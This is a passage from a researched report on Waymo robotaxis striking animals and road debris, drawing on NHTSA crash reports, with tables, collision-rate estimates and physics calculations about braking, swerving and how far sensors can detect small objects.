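Zeidan and Brigman both want Waymo to put sensors under its cars. Engineers have proposed such sensors for years. *System for monitoring underneath an autonomous vehicle* (Schwindt, 2018), a Bosch patent, describes a sensor that records the shape of the ground beneath a stationary car, stores it before the car switches off, and compares it with a second scan before the car moves. *Detection of Small Objects Under an Autonomous Vehicle Chassis* (2022), a patent application for driverless trucks, puts lidar, radar or a camera under the tractor to examine debris the truck passes over. In June 2026, China's patent office published a design by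 the carmaker BYD that starts with an image taken after the car is turned off, according to the Miami Herald.

Comparing two scans means the software does not have to recognise a cat. The car can wait if anything has appeared underneath it since it stopped. A taxi could take the first scan on arrival. The method would also react to a plastic bag that had blown under the car, and a patent is no evidence that a design works on a wet road in winter. Dirt is a weaker objection to this sensor than to one the car relies on at speed, because this sensor has to work only while the car is parked, and a car that detects a dirty lens can fall back on its other sensors. Waymo already fits cleaning systems to its cameras.

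Brigman also wants people outside the car to be able to communicate with it. In 2025 the only official method was to scan a QR code on the car, which opened a web page with contact details. That is too slow for someone with a few seconds to act. A button or a microphone that picked up shouts would be faster. People could misuse either to hold up traffic, but they can already do that by standing in front of a car. Waymo's cars have external microphones. The company says they detect sirens and railway crossings, but it does not mention using them to hear bystanders.

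The third remedy is to change how the car leaves the kerb. Changing Lanes considers a scan in all directions, a warning tone, and a limit of 5 km/h for the first three metres. The speed limit would have made little difference to KitKat because, with the acceleration used in the estimate above, the rear tyre would have covered three metres in 3.0 seconds instead of 2.7. A tone a few seconds before departure seems more promising because it gives an animal time to get out before the wheels move, though a frightened cat may stay where it is.

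*Changing Lanes* argues that slow departures would block bicycle lanes and buses, and that drivers behind might run into a car that pauses unexpectedly. This is a good argument against a long check at every pickup. At 10,000 pickups a day, 15 extra seconds each would add up to almost 42 hours. If the car waited only when an animal had gone underneath or someone was crouching beside it, say once in 1,000 pickups, the total would be two and a half minutes. Remote staff could look at the recording during the wait. This check needs no new sensor, but it depends on the software noticing the animal or person.

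Waymo does not appear to have announced any of these remedies by late 2026. Its description of its sixth-generation sensors, published in February, mentions no sensors under the car. Waymo may have changed its software without announcing it. Any improvement that needs new hardware would take time to reach the whole fleet. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 102 of the newer Ojais and about 98 of the older Jaguars at one San Francisco depot in October 2026.

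### The call for local control

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission license driverless taxis, and companies do not need a city's approval. On 4 November 2025 Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether to allow the cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). The Teamsters, a union whose drivers could lose work to driverless vehicles, joined her at a press conference outside Randa's Market.

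The resolution could only ask the state to act. Legislators had withdrawn a 2024 bill that would have let cities regulate the cars, and critics had warned that cities' rules would conflict. Fielder told KQED (2025) that giving the choice to counties should ease this concern, because California has dozens of counties but hundreds of cities. A county vote would not have made the cars better at detecting cats, and none of the experts Mission Local contacted supported her proposal. Cummings expected a "bureaucratic nightmare" and preferred to let counties ask for exemptions for particular areas.

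The DMV took no action over KitKat's death. It told The Frisc (2026) that its rules did not require Waymo to file a crash report. A Waymo spokesperson said companies must report only collisions that happen during testing, whereas most of Waymo's driving in California is commercial service. The agency was revising those rules to require reports from all driverless cars. If no one had seen KitKat's death, the federal report would have been the only public record of it. The same might have been true for the dog that a Waymo struck in the city five weeks later.

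The idea of local control spread beyond San Francisco. In January 2026, the board of San Diego's transit system voted 12 to 1 to oppose expanding driverless services without local oversight, and called for communities to have a vote (Times of San Diego, 2026). KPBS (2026) mentioned KitKat's death and Fielder's campaign in its coverage of the issue.

A state law signed in September 2026 gives cities and counties the narrower power to take legal action against companies that break new rules on emergencies, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From July 2028, companies must let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely. The rules do not give bystanders this power or provide for a local vote. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego were still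 asking for more local control in November 2026.

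## Two dogs in San Francisco and the federal record of animal strikes

Waymo cars hit animals both before and after KitKat's death. In May 2023 a car with a test operator aboard killed a small dog in San Francisco, and in November 2025 a driverless car hit another. Federal crash reports cover both collisions and at least 21 others between Waymo cars and animals.

### Toland Street, May 2023

At 10:56 a.m. on 21 May 2023, a Waymo car was driving itself along Toland Street at 23 mph when a small dog ran into the street in front of it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023) records that the dog died and the car was damaged. Waymo had already reported killing a cat and a dog in Phoenix the year before, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-3010* (2022) and *Report 30270-3841* (2022), although Fudzilla's *Waymo autonomous car kills pet dog* calls the Toland Street death the company's first reported fatality.

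*A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023) gives the fullest version of Waymo's account. The unleashed dog ran out of a homeless encampment towards the side of the car. The test operator reported that they could not see it as it came out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said its system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact".

Waymo also reconstructed the collision in simulation and compared its system with NIEON, its computer model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired. Waymo concluded that the collision was unavoidable.

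A calculation shows how that could be true. Suppose the dog appears 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path and runs at 6 metres per second. If the car is two metres wide, the dog enters its path after 0.25 seconds and leaves it after 0.58 seconds. At 23 mph (10.3 metres per second), the car hits the dog if its front was between 2.6 and 6 metres from the dog's path when the dog appeared. If the software needs half a second to start braking, the car travels 5.1 metres in that time, so braking could help only at the far end of this range.

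However, Waymo did not publish the simulation or the distance at which its software first detected the dog. The comparison with NIEON also seems to treat the car's speed as fixed. At 15 mph, the range of positions in which the car hits the dog shrinks from 3.4 metres to 2.2, so driving more slowly past parked vehicles would make such collisions rarer and less severe. A computer may also be able to avoid a collision that a modelled human driver cannot. In a 2022 study, Waymo found that its system avoided more simulated fatal crashes than NIEON did.

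### The Western Addition, November 2025

On 30 November 2025, at 8:17 p.m., a driverless Waymo was travelling north at 20 mph when its front right side hit "a domestic animal" in its lane, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025). Waymo told a local television station that the animal was a small, unleashed dog (KTVU, *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*).

The passengers were a couple and their children going home from a tree-lighting event. The father wrote on Reddit that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds (9 to 14 kilograms) and that the car kept going after hitting it. While his children cried and his wife screamed, he tapped the screen but could not work out how to stop the car. He took his family home and called Waymo, the police and the city's helpline. Then he walked back. He could hear the dog yelping from a distance, and a crowd had gathered.

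Waymo confirmed the collision in a statement to KTVU but did not mention the dog's condition, and the federal report lists only injuries. San Francisco Animal Care & Control told KTVU it had received an unconfirmed report that the owners had taken the dog to a vet, who put it down because its injuries were so severe. The dog probably died, but the agency's account is second-hand.

The stopping distance from 20 mph is just under 15 metres if the software takes one second to respond, and 10.2 metres if it takes half a second. In January 2026 a child came out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Slowing that much takes about 3.6 metres at 7 metres per second squared. A car at 20 mph that braked equally hard over that distance would have hit the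 dog at about 12 mph.

It is unclear how much room the car had in November. The federal report mentions no braking and no parked vehicle that might have hidden the dog, although Waymo's reports often include such details. The father wrote that the dog "was rolling around in the street", but he may have been describing the injured dog after the collision. If he meant before the collision, the dog was probably in plain view. A car that detects a dog 30 metres ahead at 20 mph has more than three seconds to respond, which is ample time. The father was not sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog.

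Waymo told him it would check whether anything could have prevented the collision. It does not appear to have published an answer.

### Twenty-three collisions

The table lists the collisions between Waymo cars and animals in federal crash reports from April 2022 to June 2026. An asterisk marks the five with a test operator aboard.

| Month | Place | Animal | Speed (mph) | Time | Slowed before contact | Outcome for the animal |
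|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022* | Phoenix | Cat | 24 | 11:30 p.m. | Only afterwards | Died |
| Aug 2022* | Phoenix | Dog | 23 | 11:30 p.m. | Not mentioned | Died |
| May 2023* | San Francisco | Dog | 23 | 10:56 a.m. | Not mentioned | Died |
| May 2024* | San Francisco | Raccoon | 61 | 11:16 p.m. | Not mentioned | Not given |
| Jun 2024 | Phoenix | Apparently a cat | 35 | 4:37 a.m. | Not mentioned | Not given |
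| Aug 2024 | San Francisco | Dog | 12 | 10:36 p.m. | Yes | Injured |
| Aug 2024 | Phoenix | Dog | 20 | 8:23 p.m. | Yes | Injured |
| Oct 2024 | San Francisco | Dog | 31 | 10:12 a.m. | Not mentioned | Not given |
| Nov 2024 | Inglewood | Rabbit | 14 | 9:17 p.m. | Not mentioned | Died |
| Dec 2024 | Phoenix | Dog | 30 | 9:50 p.m. | Not mentioned | Not given |
| Jan 2025 | Tempe | Domestic animal | 21 | 4:53 p.m. | Not mentioned | Died |
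| Mar 2025 | Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 18 | 10:21 p.m. | Not mentioned | Injured |
| May 2025 | Phoenix | Domestic animal | 20 | 9:14 a.m. | Not mentioned | Injured |
| May 2025 | Paradise Valley | Cat | Not given | 8:50 a.m. | Yes | Ran away |
| Sep 2025 | Austin | Domestic animal | 16 | 2:45 a.m. | Not mentioned | Injured |
| Sep 2025 | Austin | Apparently a cat | 26 | 11:34 p.m. | Not mentioned | Injured |
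| Oct 2025 | San Francisco | Cat (KitKat) | 5 | 11:40 p.m. | Not mentioned | Died |
| Nov 2025 | San Francisco | Dog | 20 | 8:17 p.m. | Not mentioned | Injured |
| Dec 2025 | San Francisco | Bird | Not given | 2:37 p.m. | Only afterwards | Not given |
| Jan 2026* | Del Valle, near Austin | Raccoon | 49 | 3:02 a.m. | Yes | Not given |
| May 2026 | Burlingame | Deer | 48 | 1:03 a.m. | Not mentioned | Not given |
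| May 2026 | Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 28 | 1:15 p.m. | Yes | Injured |
| Jun 2026 | San Francisco | Dog | 16 | 11:18 p.m. | Yes | Injured |

Eight of the animals were dogs, and five were cats or appeared to be cats. There were also two raccoons, a rabbit, a deer, a bird and five domestic animals of unstated species. The median speed was 23 mph. Sixteen of the collisions happened between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m.

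Six of the 23 reports mention the car slowing before contact, two mention it slowing only after contact, and the other 15 do not mention slowing. The car may still have braked in some of those 15 collisions, because the narratives are short and companies choose what to include. In nine of the 23 collisions, the animal came out from between or behind parked or stopped vehicles. In Tempe, for example, the car was passing a queue of stopped traffic at 21 mph when an animal emerged from a gap in it (NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822* (2025)).

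In December 2025 the No Kill Advocacy Center, an American animal-welfare group, published *Waymo hits a dog*, which counts at least 14 collisions since mid-2021 and five deaths. Both numbers match the table when it is limited to reports up to September 2025 that Waymo filed under the category "Animal", so the group probably filtered by category. Its count leaves out a dog in Phoenix, which NHTSA's *Report 30270-8612* (2024) lists as "Other, see Narrative", and the cat in Paradise Valley, which is listed under "SUV" because an SUV then hit the Waymo. Adding these two collisions, as well as those with KitKat and the dog in the Western Addition, brings the total by the end of November 2025 to at least 18 collisions and six deaths, or seven if that dog died.

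By the end of June 2026 the total was at least 23 collisions. The number of recorded deaths had not risen, but seven reports give no outcome, including those on the deer and both raccoons. Counting rows can overstate the number of collisions because one collision can have more than one report. For example, the contractor that employed Waymo's test operators filed a second report, NHTSA's *Report 30531-7966* (2024), on the raccoon that was hit in 2024.

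The table covers only Waymo. In July 2025, a Zoox test car hit a dog that had followed a ball out from between parked cars in San Francisco (NHTSA's *Report 30610-11514* (2025)).

### Animals lying down, and Volvo's kangaroos

Two of the dogs were lying still. In Phoenix, a Waymo going 30 mph hit a dog "lying motionless in the lane of travel" (NHTSA, *Report 30270-9569*, 2025). In San Francisco, the vehicle ahead had apparently hit the other dog before a Waymo reached it at 31 mph (NHTSA, *Report 30270-9177*, 2024).

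A sudden movement cannot explain these two collisions. From 30 mph, a car with a half-second response stops in about 20 metres, well within its lidar's range. The vehicle ahead may have hidden the dog in San Francisco until the last moment. Otherwise, the software may have failed to detect a low, still shape, or may have treated it as debris that was safe to drive over. A dog lying on its side looks quite unlike a standing one, and when it is still, a tracker has no movement to follow. The reports do not show which explanation is right.

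Volvo had a different problem with kangaroos, in a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. In 2017 its technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that Volvo's large-animal detection system, developed with moose in Sweden, had trouble judging how far away kangaroos were. The system used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was, and closer again when it landed.

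The geometry is simple. If a camera at height h detects an animal's feet at an angle θ below the horizon, and the feet are on the road, the animal is at a distance h/tan θ. If the feet are actually at a height k above the road and the true distance is d, the same formula gives

estimated distance = dh/(h − k)

A kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground appears to be 49 metres away to a camera mounted at a height of 1.3 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimated distance drops by 19 metres in a fraction of a second, which would ruin any estimate of its speed. Lidar avoids this error because it measures distance directly, but the software still has to predict where the next hop will end.

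### Strikes per million miles

A collision rate must use collisions and miles from the same kind of driving. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, which reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so the rate excludes the five collisions with a test operator aboard and counts the other 18.

Eighteen collisions in 271.3 million miles is 0.07 per million miles, or about one every 15 million. Chance can have a large effect on a number this small. The usual way to allow for this is to treat the collisions as independent random events, whose number follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the average number then runs from 10.7, at which 18 or more collisions would have a 2.5% chance, to 28.4, at which 18 or fewer would. This gives an interval for the rate of 0.04 to 0.10 per million miles.

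The next table uses two mileage figures to split the rate by period. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives roughly 50 million driverless miles for 2021 to 2024, and Waymo had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025.

| Period | Driverless collisions with animals | Million miles | Rate per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 6 | 50 | 0.12 (0.04–0.26) |
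| 2025 | 9 | 121 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) |
| January–June 2026 | 3 | 101 | 0.03 (0.01–0.09) |
| All | 18 | 271 | 0.07 (0.04–0.10) |

The rate seems to be falling, but the intervals overlap. If the underlying rate had stayed constant, there would have been about a 6% chance that three or fewer of the 18 collisions happened in 2026.

A change in the reporting rules may also explain part of the fall. Teoh and colleagues note that companies originally had to report any physical contact, but since 16 June 2025 the order has set minimum thresholds for property damage, similar to those for police reports. In all three collisions with wild animals since then (the bird, the second raccoon and the deer), Waymo filed a report because a vehicle needed towing. Collisions with pets still appear in the record even when no vehicle was towed, apparently because an injured pet counts as damaged property. If a Waymo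 now runs over a squirrel without being damaged, the collision probably won't appear in the federal record.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for missing reports. The true rate of contact with animals of all kinds must be higher than 0.07, perhaps much higher.

### The missing human baseline

No one knows whether 0.07 is better or worse than the figure for human drivers. Drivers rarely report hitting an animal unless the collision damages the car or injures someone. Around half of all crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its study by Teoh and colleagues. The unreported share must be far larger for collisions with cats and squirrels.

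Suppose police records for a city show 0.02 animal strikes per million miles. If drivers report half of their strikes, the true human rate is 0.04, which is lower than Waymo's. If they report one in fifty, the true rate is 1 per million, about fifteen times Waymo's. Nobody knows what share drivers report, so police records can't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers hit animals more often.

Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem for ordinary crashes. They read the narratives of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% would or might have been reported. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The method works because police records contain a fair number of comparable human crashes. If applied to animal strikes,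 it would exclude almost all of Waymo's and leave very few human ones for comparison.

After the collision in the Western Addition, Waymo told KTVU that its cars had a rate of injury-causing crashes 11 times lower than that of human drivers. That figure covers injuries to people and does not measure how well the cars avoid dogs.

Cameras in ordinary drivers' cars could provide a baseline, since they record strikes that nobody reports. Teoh and colleagues caution that data from existing studies of this kind are hard to obtain or cover only one place and period. The comparison would also have to match the time of day, because about 70% of the 23 animal strikes happened at night, compared with 41% of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes, but no company publishes its mileage by hour. Even a reliable human average would be a modest standard, because it includes drivers who are drunk or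 looking at their phones.

### Braking and swerving

Braking for an animal can injure people. In May 2025 a Waymo in Paradise Valley, Arizona, braked as a cat entered its lane just beyond a green light. The car touched the cat and stopped, and the cat ran away. An SUV then hit the Waymo from behind, and another car hit two of the stopped vehicles. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025) records an airbag deployment and a tow.

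Seven months later, a Waymo in Phoenix slowed and began to change lanes for a dog. The car behind ran into it, and the Waymo's passenger was taken to hospital with minor injuries (NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025)). In San Francisco, another car was hit from behind as it slowed for a flock of low-flying birds (NHTSA's *Report 30270-12061* (2025)). In Los Angeles, a Waymo braked for a dog, and the car behind swerved, clipped the Waymo and then struck the dog (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10837* (2025)).

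None of the 23 reports in the table lists an injured person, though one gives the severity as unknown. Nobody files a report when a car brakes for a dog, misses it and drives on, so the table omits the times braking worked and is no basis for concluding that the cars should brake less.

How hard the car should brake depends on the traffic behind it. Suppose a Waymo is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with another car 15 metres behind, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the Waymo brakes equally hard, it stops in 12.8 metres and the car behind hits it at about 19 mph. If the Waymo brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the cars stay at least 9 metres apart, but the Waymo needs 30 metres to stop. A driverless car continually measures the gap behind it, which few human drivers can do in an emergency, so it can brake fully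 when the road behind is clear and more gently when another car is close.

Hard braking also puts passengers without seatbelts at risk, and three of the 23 reports mention such passengers. NHTSA closed investigations of Cruise and Zoox after each company recalled its software to reduce unexpected braking.

Swerving helps most at high speeds, where it is also most dangerous. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.7 seconds to move over one metre. At 20 mph it travels 6.3 metres in that time, more than the 5.7 metres it needs to brake to a stop. At 45 mph it travels 14 metres, about half its braking distance, but an error at that speed could put it into oncoming traffic. The animal may also run the way the car swerves. In June 2026 a Waymo in San Francisco slowed and steered left for a dog that had come from the right, but the dog kept crossing and made contact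 with the front right side of the car (NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026)).

There is more reason to avoid a large animal, because hitting it endangers the people in the car. In Burlingame, near San Francisco, a deer ran into the road from the right and a driverless Waymo hit it at 48 mph with an unbelted passenger aboard. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) does not mention slowing. A car at that speed needs about 44 metres to stop, assuming a half-second response, so the Waymo may have had no chance to stop in time. Even a small animal can disable a car at freeway speed. Near Austin, a Waymo slowed for a raccoon at 49 mph but still hit it and had to be towed (NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026)).

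The No Kill Advocacy Center wants a law requiring driverless cars to brake for cats and other small animals. It cites a 2022 study, *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, which found that carmakers' systems protected only animals big enough to damage the car. This is no longer true of Waymo, whose cars have braked for cats, small dogs and birds. A law would have to specify how much risk to people is acceptable to save a cat, and an unconditional duty to brake would not account for the risk of a rear-end collision. At 20 mph on a quiet street with nobody following, there is little reason not to brake as hard as possible.

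### After a light impact

A driver who hits a dog usually feels or hears it, but the car's motion barely changes. When a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits an animal of mass m and pushes it along, the car's speed drops by

vm/(M + m)

A 2,200-kilogram car that hits an 11-kilogram dog at 20 mph slows by 0.1 mph, which a bump in the road could easily mask. To detect the impact, the software needs other evidence, such as a sound or the dog's tracked position meeting the edge of the car.

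At least one Waymo has detected a collision with a much lighter animal. In December 2025, a car in San Francisco stopped while entering an intersection "after detecting a collision with a bird in flight", according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13486* (2025). A half-kilogram bird would slow a car travelling at 20 mph by less than 0.01 mph, so the software almost certainly did not rely on the jolt to detect it. After the Waymo stopped, the car behind ran into it.

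By the father's account, the car in the Western Addition had hit a much heavier animal weeks earlier and kept going. The software may have missed the impact, or it may have detected it and continued the trip. Waymo's federal report does not show which happened, because the father had already told the company about the collision. According to the NTSB, the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica two months later stopped almost at once, and a remote agent called 911.

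A car that drives on after hitting an animal can make its injuries worse. The Zoox test car's underbody struck the dog that had followed a ball, and the operator stopped and reversed to free the dog. After the collision in June 2026, the dog's leash was caught under the Waymo's front tyre, so moving off could have dragged the dog. With no operator aboard, someone watching remotely would have to notice the trapped leash. The father in the Western Addition suggested the car check on its passengers when it detects panicked screaming, but an obvious way to stop the car would have helped him sooner.

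California's Vehicle Code requires a driver who damages property to stop at the nearest safe place and notify the owner, or leave a note and tell the police. State law treats dogs as personal property, and the state's report on the Toland Street collision listed the dog under property damage, Guzman found. A driver who hits someone's dog must therefore stop, but the rule doesn't apply to a raccoon, because it has no owner. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the code treats whoever engaged the automated driving system as the operator, so the duty presumably falls on Waymo.

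Waymo could argue that its staff met part of this duty after the collision in the Western Addition. The father wrote that the company was sending people to look for the owner and offer veterinary help, according to Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*. But the car did not stop, and San Francisco Animal Care & Control received no report about the dog until the next day.

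## Debris on streets and freeways

A plank in the road stays still, unlike a dog, but it is lower and harder to detect, and sometimes the right response is to drive over it. Human drivers struggle with debris too. AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with 72 deaths a year. The foundation's researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan and applied the proportions they found to national crash databases. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, accounted for 29% of the debris crashes in Michigan, and lost cargo such as sofas and mattresses for 19%. In another 21%, the police report did not identify the object.

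Wiacek counted 106 collisions in which a light vehicle with no test operator drove forward into something other than moving traffic. In 88, the vehicle hit a stationary or other object. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) attributes 17% of the 106, or about 18 collisions, to fallen debris. When a test operator was aboard and the automated system was driving, the share was 33%, or seven of 21 collisions. These counts end in June 2025.

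The table lists 15 collisions between Waymo cars and debris, based on federal crash reports. It is not a complete count. The automated driving system was in control in all 15, and an asterisk marks the one report that mentions a test operator.

| Month | Place | Object | Speed (mph) | Position or movement | Response before contact | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2024 | Chandler | Small round object | 44 | In the lane | Not mentioned | Damage |
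| Aug 2024 | Scottsdale | Piece of wood | 44 | In the lane | Not mentioned | Flat tyre |
| Dec 2024 | Culver City | Not specified | 15 | In the lane | Not mentioned | Fire in wheel well |
| Jan 2025* | Tempe (freeway) | Small piece of debris | 64 | Flew into the road | Not mentioned | Damage |
| Jun 2025 | Austin | Not specified | 31 | Vehicle ahead set it moving | Not mentioned | Tow |
| Jul 2025 | San Francisco | Small dumbbell | 7 | In the lane | Not mentioned | Damage to dumbbell |
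| Nov 2025 | Culver City | Fallen street sign | 39 | In the lane | Not mentioned | Tow |
| Dec 2025 | Brisbane, California | Hand truck | 7 | Fell from a truck's trailer | Not mentioned | Property damage |
| Jan 2026 | Mesa (freeway) | Trash can | 65 | Bounced off an SUV | Not mentioned | Damage |
| Jan 2026 | San Francisco | Suitcase | 12 | Fell from an SUV | Began to slow | Dragged suitcase |
| Apr 2026 | San Mateo (freeway) | Not specified | 63 | Flew over the median | Began to slow | Tow |
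| Apr 2026 | Mountain View | Not specified | Not given | In the lane | Not mentioned | Stopped, then hit from behind |
| May 2026 | Phoenix | Not specified | 20 | In the road | Steered left | Tow |
| May 2026 | Sunnyvale | Spare tyre | 26 | Bounced towards the car | Slowed | Damage |
| Jun 2026 | Los Angeles | Metal pipe | 34 | Came from the opposite side | Not mentioned | Tow |

Three more Waymo cars needed a tow in April and May 2026 after debris hit their tyres. Platform Aeronaut lists one in Mesa at 45 mph and two in Los Angeles at 35 and 19 mph. As with animals, the reports don't include objects that the cars avoided or safely drove over.

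### Objects that fall or fly into the lane

Waymo opened freeway rides in late 2025 and first pulled its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Two of the collisions in the table happened on freeways in that period.

In San Mateo, California, a piece of debris came loose on the opposite side of the freeway, flew over the concrete median and landed in a Waymo's lane. Platform Aeronaut records that the car, travelling at 63 mph, began to slow before its front right side hit the debris. At that speed, a car decelerating at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 71 metres if it responds in half a second, and in about 99 metres if a human driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond. The report does not give the distance at which the debris landed, but if it was less than 71 metres, neither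 the Waymo nor a human driver could have stopped in time.

In Mesa, Arizona, an SUV ahead of the Waymo in the next lane hit a trash can, which bounced off and rolled into the path of the Waymo at 65 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. Software that predicts each object's path separately is unlikely to slow for a trash can in another lane. The Cruise car in San Francisco had a similar weakness in 2023, when its software did not account for a possible collision between a pedestrian and a Nissan. It is unclear whether the Waymo could detect the trash can before the SUV hit it.

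A vehicle ahead can also hide debris completely. In Austin, the vehicle in front of a Waymo hit a stationary piece of debris, and the Waymo then hit it as it moved across the road (Platform Aeronaut). Take the simpler case in which the vehicle in front drives over an object without moving it. The car behind then has only its following distance in which to stop. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the gap it needs in seconds:

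gap = t + v/2a

A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs a gap of 1.5 seconds to stop short of an object at 31 mph, and 2.6 seconds at 65 mph. With a two-second gap, it can stop on the street, but on the freeway it would hit the object at about 34 mph.

A visible warning preceded two of the collisions. A Waymo in San Francisco was following an SUV with its liftgate open when a suitcase fell out. The Waymo began to slow but ran over the suitcase and dragged it (Platform Aeronaut). In Brisbane, south of San Francisco, a hand truck fell from a heavy truck whose trailer door was open, and the Waymo behind ran over it (Platform Aeronaut). The faster of the two Waymos was travelling at 12 mph. A car stops from that speed in less than 5 metres, so following slightly farther behind would probably have prevented both collisions. The software may have detected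 the open doors without treating them as a sign of loose cargo, much as the car that killed KitKat apparently ignored the woman crouching beside it.

In Sunnyvale, a spare tyre fell off a motorhome and bounced back towards a Waymo. The car slowed to yield, according to Platform Aeronaut, but braking was not enough, as the tyre could have hit even a stationary car.

### Objects already in the road

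In seven of the 15 collisions, the object was apparently lying still. Only the Phoenix report mentions a response before contact. The Waymo, travelling at 20 mph, began to steer left around some debris but hit it with its front right side (Platform Aeronaut). The software had evidently detected the debris, but it may have done so too late or misjudged the width. Braking might have worked better, because at low speed a car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve.

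In the other six, the software either failed to detect the object in time or judged it safe to drive over. A Waymo's tyre hit the dumbbell in San Francisco at 7 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. A car at that speed stops in a little over two metres, so detection range is unlikely to explain the collision. The software may have treated the dumbbell as harmless because it was small, or failed to detect it so close to the car.

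Low objects cause many of the collisions. Ten of the 18, including the three that damaged tyres in 2026, involved contact with a wheel, a tyre or the underbody. In Culver City, for example, a Waymo's underbody hit a fallen street sign at 39 mph, and the car needed a tow (Platform Aeronaut).

Driving on after hitting debris can make the damage worse. In the earlier Culver City collision, debris lodged in the wheel well and caught fire as the car kept going, according to Platform Aeronaut. But stopping immediately also has risks. After a Waymo's tyre hit debris in Mountain View, the Waymo stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on, and another car hit it from behind (Platform Aeronaut). To choose well, the software has to assess how badly the car is damaged, which may not be obvious. Waymo learned of the damage from the metal pipe in Los Angeles only after an additional maintenance inspection,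 according to Platform Aeronaut.

In New Orleans in September 2026, a Waymo was driving itself along a street narrowed by debris and parked vehicles. It steered left, and the test operator took over and continued towards the kerb, where the car hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. The Machine Record reports that the operator went to hospital with minor injuries. This crash does not belong in the count because a human was driving at impact, although the software's steering may have prompted the takeover.

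### How far away a car can detect a small object

At 65 mph (29.1 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 60 metres to stop. At a gentle 3 metres per second squared, it needs 141 metres. A half-second delay before braking adds 15 metres to each distance. To stop gently, the software must detect an object and recognise the danger from about 155 metres away.

An object of height h at distance d spans an angle of about 57.3 × h/d degrees. A block of wood 15 centimetres high spans 0.09 degrees at 100 metres. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, a single scan will usually hit the block with one beam and sometimes with none.

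A single beam is weak evidence at that distance, because a slight rise in the road could produce the same reading as the block. Adjacent beams from a lidar mounted two metres above the road reach the surface there about 9 metres apart. Three beams would outline the block better, but they can all hit it only within about 29 metres. A car at 65 mph that began its half-second response at that point would still hit the block at about 57 mph.

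Combining lidar scans helps because the software can check whether successive returns come from the same place on the road. At ten scans a second, collecting ten sets of returns takes one second, during which the car travels 29 metres. Cameras have finer resolution. At 60 pixels per degree, the block would be about five pixels high at 100 metres, which may be enough to detect a light object on dark asphalt but leaves little detail for identifying it.

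A sensor's maximum range is a poor guide to how early a car will respond to debris. Waymo's figure of up to 500 metres describes its sensors' overall coverage, not the distance at which they can detect a block of wood. The AAA Foundation cites a 2022 study by Ramaiah and Kundu in which a system with paired cameras detected small, static debris with 90% accuracy. That figure is hard to apply to a freeway without the detection distance and the number of false alarms, and the same is true of scores on image datasets of lost cargo.

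Detecting objects from far away matters even more for trucks, because a loaded truck generally takes longer to stop than a car. In a company post, Aurora (2023) claims that one of its trucks recognised a ladder more than 150 metres away and steered around it. Its trucks still carried operators at the time. If the truck was travelling at 65 mph, it had just over five seconds before reaching the ladder, enough for a smooth lane change but slightly too little for the gentle stop calculated above.

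The ladder is easier to detect than a block of wood. A three-metre ladder lying across a lane spans more than a degree at 150 metres, which allows many more beams to hit it. Aurora chose the example and does not give a detection range for smaller objects or the share of debris that its trucks miss.

### Driving over, steering around or braking

A large plastic bag is usually harmless, but a much smaller metal plate can puncture a tyre or flip up under the car, so the software cannot judge danger by size alone. It can also use movement, since a bag flutters in the wind and lifts when cars pass. Radar can help tell the two apart because metal reflects radio waves strongly and thin plastic barely does. Neither sign is reliable, because a bag may have a brick in it and a plate lying flat reflects most of the radar signal away from the car. Cameras provide other clues, such as texture and colour,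 but at least ten of the 18 collisions happened in the dark.

The car also doesn't need to be certain. Let p be the probability that the object would cause harm if the car drove over it, H the cost of that harm, and A the expected cost of avoiding the object. Avoiding it makes sense when

p > A/H

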